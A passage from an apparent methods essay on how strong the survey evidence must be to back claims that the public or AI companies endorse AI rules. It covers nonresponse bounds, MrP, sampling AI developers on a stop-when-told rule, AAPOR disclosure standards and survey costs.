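In *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) calculate how assumptions about non-responders change the total margin of error of the New York Times and Siena College poll. Assuming that between 30% and 70% of non-responders preferred Trump reduces it from about 49 points to 19.7. Assuming instead that non-responders were no more likely than responders to prefer him, and at most 10 points less likely, reduces it to 5.1. The second assumption also moves the estimate for Trump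 from 54.4% to 49.5%, so a fairly small difference between responders and non-responders could change who was ahead.

Even a small bias can matter when the margin of error is narrow. *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete data via unmeasured confounding* (2023) examines a survey of sexual behaviour in Edinburgh. The largest bias it considers is about 3% of the estimate, but this is roughly three standard errors, enough to put the true figure outside the usual confidence interval.

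Researchers can also test their weights. In the bank example, they might weight by age and education but have no population figures for trust in banks. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) offers tools for judging how much bias an omitted trait like this could cause. It warns that the analysis is only as good as the researchers' understanding of their subject. This is a limitation for AI values, since nobody knows much about why people answer or ignore surveys on them.

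Hardly any opinion poll could meet all these requirements, but most polls only need to give a rough idea of what people think. A claim that three-quarters of the public agree in each of 20 countries needs better evidence because it is much stronger, and because developers may use it to justify a rule for people who never had a say.

### Filling in small groups

Even a random sample may contain very few people from some groups. *Multilevel regression with poststratification* (MrP), the method behind the adjusted Xbox poll, is a way to deal with this. Its two steps are easiest to follow with numbers:

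| Group | Share of adults | Estimated acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45, online | 45% | 85% |
| 45 and over, online | 30% | 80% |
| Under 45, offline | 5% | 70% |
| 45 and over, offline | 20% | 60% |

In the first step, a statistical model estimates acceptance in each group. If only 12 respondents were under 45 and offline, and six of them accepted the rule, the model would move the estimate from 50% towards the acceptance rate among similar people, perhaps to 70%. In the second step, researchers multiply each estimate by the group's share of the population and add the results. Here the total is about 78%, whereas a survey of internet users alone would have found 83%.

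The second step requires census tables that combine all the traits, and Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, notes that governments often withhold detailed ones for privacy. In this example, the census might report only that half of adults are under 45 and a quarter are offline. Researchers usually fill the gap by assuming, for example, that age and internet access are unrelated. Marbach instead calculates the lowest and highest results that fit the separate tables. Here those would be 77.5% and 78.8%, so the missing table hardly matters. Marbach tested the method on Swiss referendums and found the ranges narrow enough to distinguish places with more support from those with less.

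MrP works well only with traits that strongly predict the answer, as *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) explains, and a census rarely records the best predictors of opinion. The method can also be biased if participation depends on the answers people would give, according to *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data* (2023). So, like ordinary weighting, it can't replace the follow-up, though it is useful for estimating opinion in small regions or groups.

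### A claim about institutions

The second design starts with a list of institutions that includes those that have published nothing. Researchers might want to test the claim that at least 75% of the 20 companies that train the largest AI models require those models to stop when an authorised person tells them to. They could rank companies by the computing power they use for training, and publish the list before reading any of the companies' documents.

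If there are only 20 large companies to study, researchers can include them all. For a larger population, they could borrow a method from business surveys, which usually include every large firm and a random sample of small ones. Suppose there are also 400 smaller developers and the researchers sample 100 of them, so each one sampled represents four. If 16 of the 20 large companies and 60 of the 100 small ones have the rule, the estimate for all 420 is 16 + 4 × 60 = 256, or 61%. Because this figure mostly describes small companies, the researchers should also report the 80% for the large ones.

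The researchers then ask every company that hasn't published an answer. Business surveys spend more on each large firm than on each small one. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, by Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, describes progressively more expensive follow-up for large firms and no personal contact for small ones. Expensive follow-up makes sense for AI developers too, because one missing answer among 20 can change the result by 5 points. A small developer may have nobody who handles such requests, so the question should be short.

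It should also describe a case, such as an AI agent that is halfway through moving a customer's money when an employee tells it to stop. One company may require the agent to stop at once, and another may let it finish the transfer so the money doesn't go missing. Both could honestly say they support human control.

The researchers code each company as endorsing the rule, rejecting it, endorsing it conditionally, or unknown. If 13 endorse it, one rejects it, three endorse it with conditions and three won't say, between 65% and 80% endorse it unconditionally, and between 80% and 95% endorse it at least conditionally. The researchers can therefore claim that three-quarters of the companies accept some version of the rule, but not that three-quarters accept it without exceptions. These figures have no sampling error because the researchers asked every company on the list.

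A company can say yes without meaning it, and Meta's leaked rules for chatbots show how much a company's internal practice can differ from what it would say publicly. The researchers should ask for the internal rule or for test results, and record whether each code relies on a document or only on a statement. If six of the 13 endorsing companies copied the same industry pledge, the researchers should report both the 13 endorsements and the eight separate texts.

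### What the researchers should publish

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) sets disclosure standards that cover both designs. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires researchers to publish certain information along with their results. For a survey, this includes:

- who paid for it, the exact questions, the languages and the dates
- whether the sample was a probability sample, and for one that was, which parts of the population it could not reach
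- how the researchers calculated the weights, and whether the margin of error reflects the design effect
- what AI did in collecting or processing the data, and how people checked it.

Researchers who analyze documents must explain how they chose which texts to include and say whether they covered the whole population. They must also report how many human coders they used and any measure of agreement between them. Researchers who study institutions should also publish the code they assigned to each one, with the passage or reply behind it, so that an institution can object if they have misread its position.

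The 2026 revision also says that AI-generated answers don't come from research participants, and that researchers shouldn't call such data a poll or survey. In a summary for members before the vote, AAPOR (2026) explained that it would review the code more often, instead of every five years, because AI is changing the field so quickly.

AAPOR's rule on opt-in samples allows researchers to give a measure of precision only if they describe the model behind that measure and how they validated its assumptions. Anthropic's appendix on its survey of Americans describes the quotas and weights clearly, but it gives a margin of ±0.6 points for an opt-in panel without describing such a model.

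For claims of consensus, the code is too lenient about response rates. It requires researchers to provide the figures needed to calculate a response rate only on request, within 30 days. Readers can't work out the bounds without the response rate, so it should appear next to the headline percentage.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The following claims run roughly from weak to strong, though those about institutions and those about the public aren't strictly comparable.

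| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Among the English-language documents found, most mention X | The search terms, the rules for including documents, and the coded list |
| Most of the volunteers who answered accept X | The exact question, how people joined, and the number of answers |
| Most users of a product accept X | A random sample of accounts, the response rate, and a follow-up or sensitivity analysis |
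| A majority of adults in a country probably accept X | A weighted panel, and an analysis of how unequal participation would have to be to reverse the result |
| At least 15 of the 20 largest developers endorse X | A list drawn up in advance, a question to every silent company, and published codes |
| At least 75% of adults in a country accept X | A probability sample that includes people offline, and a lower figure above 75% after allowing for both sampling error and non-response |
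| At least 75% of adults in each of 20 countries accept X | The same in every country, with questions that work equally well in each language |
| They also accept X when it conflicts with Y | All of this, with cases and trade-offs in the questionnaire |

A claim that "the world" agrees would require even more, since 20 countries are only about a tenth of the total. The researchers would have to cover nearly all countries, or a random sample of them, and weight the results by population.

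### Cost and narrower claims

At an invented price of $100 an interview, 42,700 interviews would cost about $4.3 million. Following up 500 people in each country at $200 each would add $2 million. Real prices vary a lot between countries, but a large AI company or a group of governments could probably afford the total, and most university teams probably could not.

Researchers with a fixed budget can often improve the result by interviewing fewer people and using the savings to reduce bias. Groves and Lyberg, in *Total survey error*, argue that the lasting value of the total survey error framework is that it helps researchers balance costs against different kinds of error when they design a survey. A survey with a standard error of 1.5 points and a bias of 5 points has a total error of 5.2 points, the square root of the sum of their squares. Doubling the sample lowers the total error only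 to 5.1 points. Halving the sample and spending the savings on a follow-up that halves the bias lowers it to 3.3.

Following up only some nonrespondents also saves money. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, describe how the Canadian Social Survey limited its telephone follow-up to a random subsample. But if the subsample is too small, follow-up can make some results less accurate. In the nurses' survey, it cut the estimated total error in the share of men by about 70% but made the error in the hospital ratings more than four times as large. The ratings had no bias to remove, and the combined result relied heavily on a few hundred people. The researchers couldn't have known which results were biased without the follow-up.

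A narrower claim, such as one about Claude's users rather than the public, is often better. Anthropic's monthly survey of Claude users samples from a complete list of personal accounts at least two weeks old. Anthropic could report the response rate and use its own records to check whether people who ignore the invitation use Claude differently from those who accept it. For a rule about how Claude should treat its users, this survey might be more relevant than a costly survey of the public.

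Lowering the threshold also makes the claim easier to defend. With the same 40% response rate and 90% agreement, a majority accepts the bank rule if 24% of non-responders accept it, instead of the 65% needed for the higher threshold, and a modest follow-up could establish that.

Cheap samples can also provide good evidence against near-unanimity. If 30% of an opt-in panel reject a rule, the claim that 95% of the public accept it is hard to defend, because opponents would have to be about eight times as likely as supporters to be in the sample.
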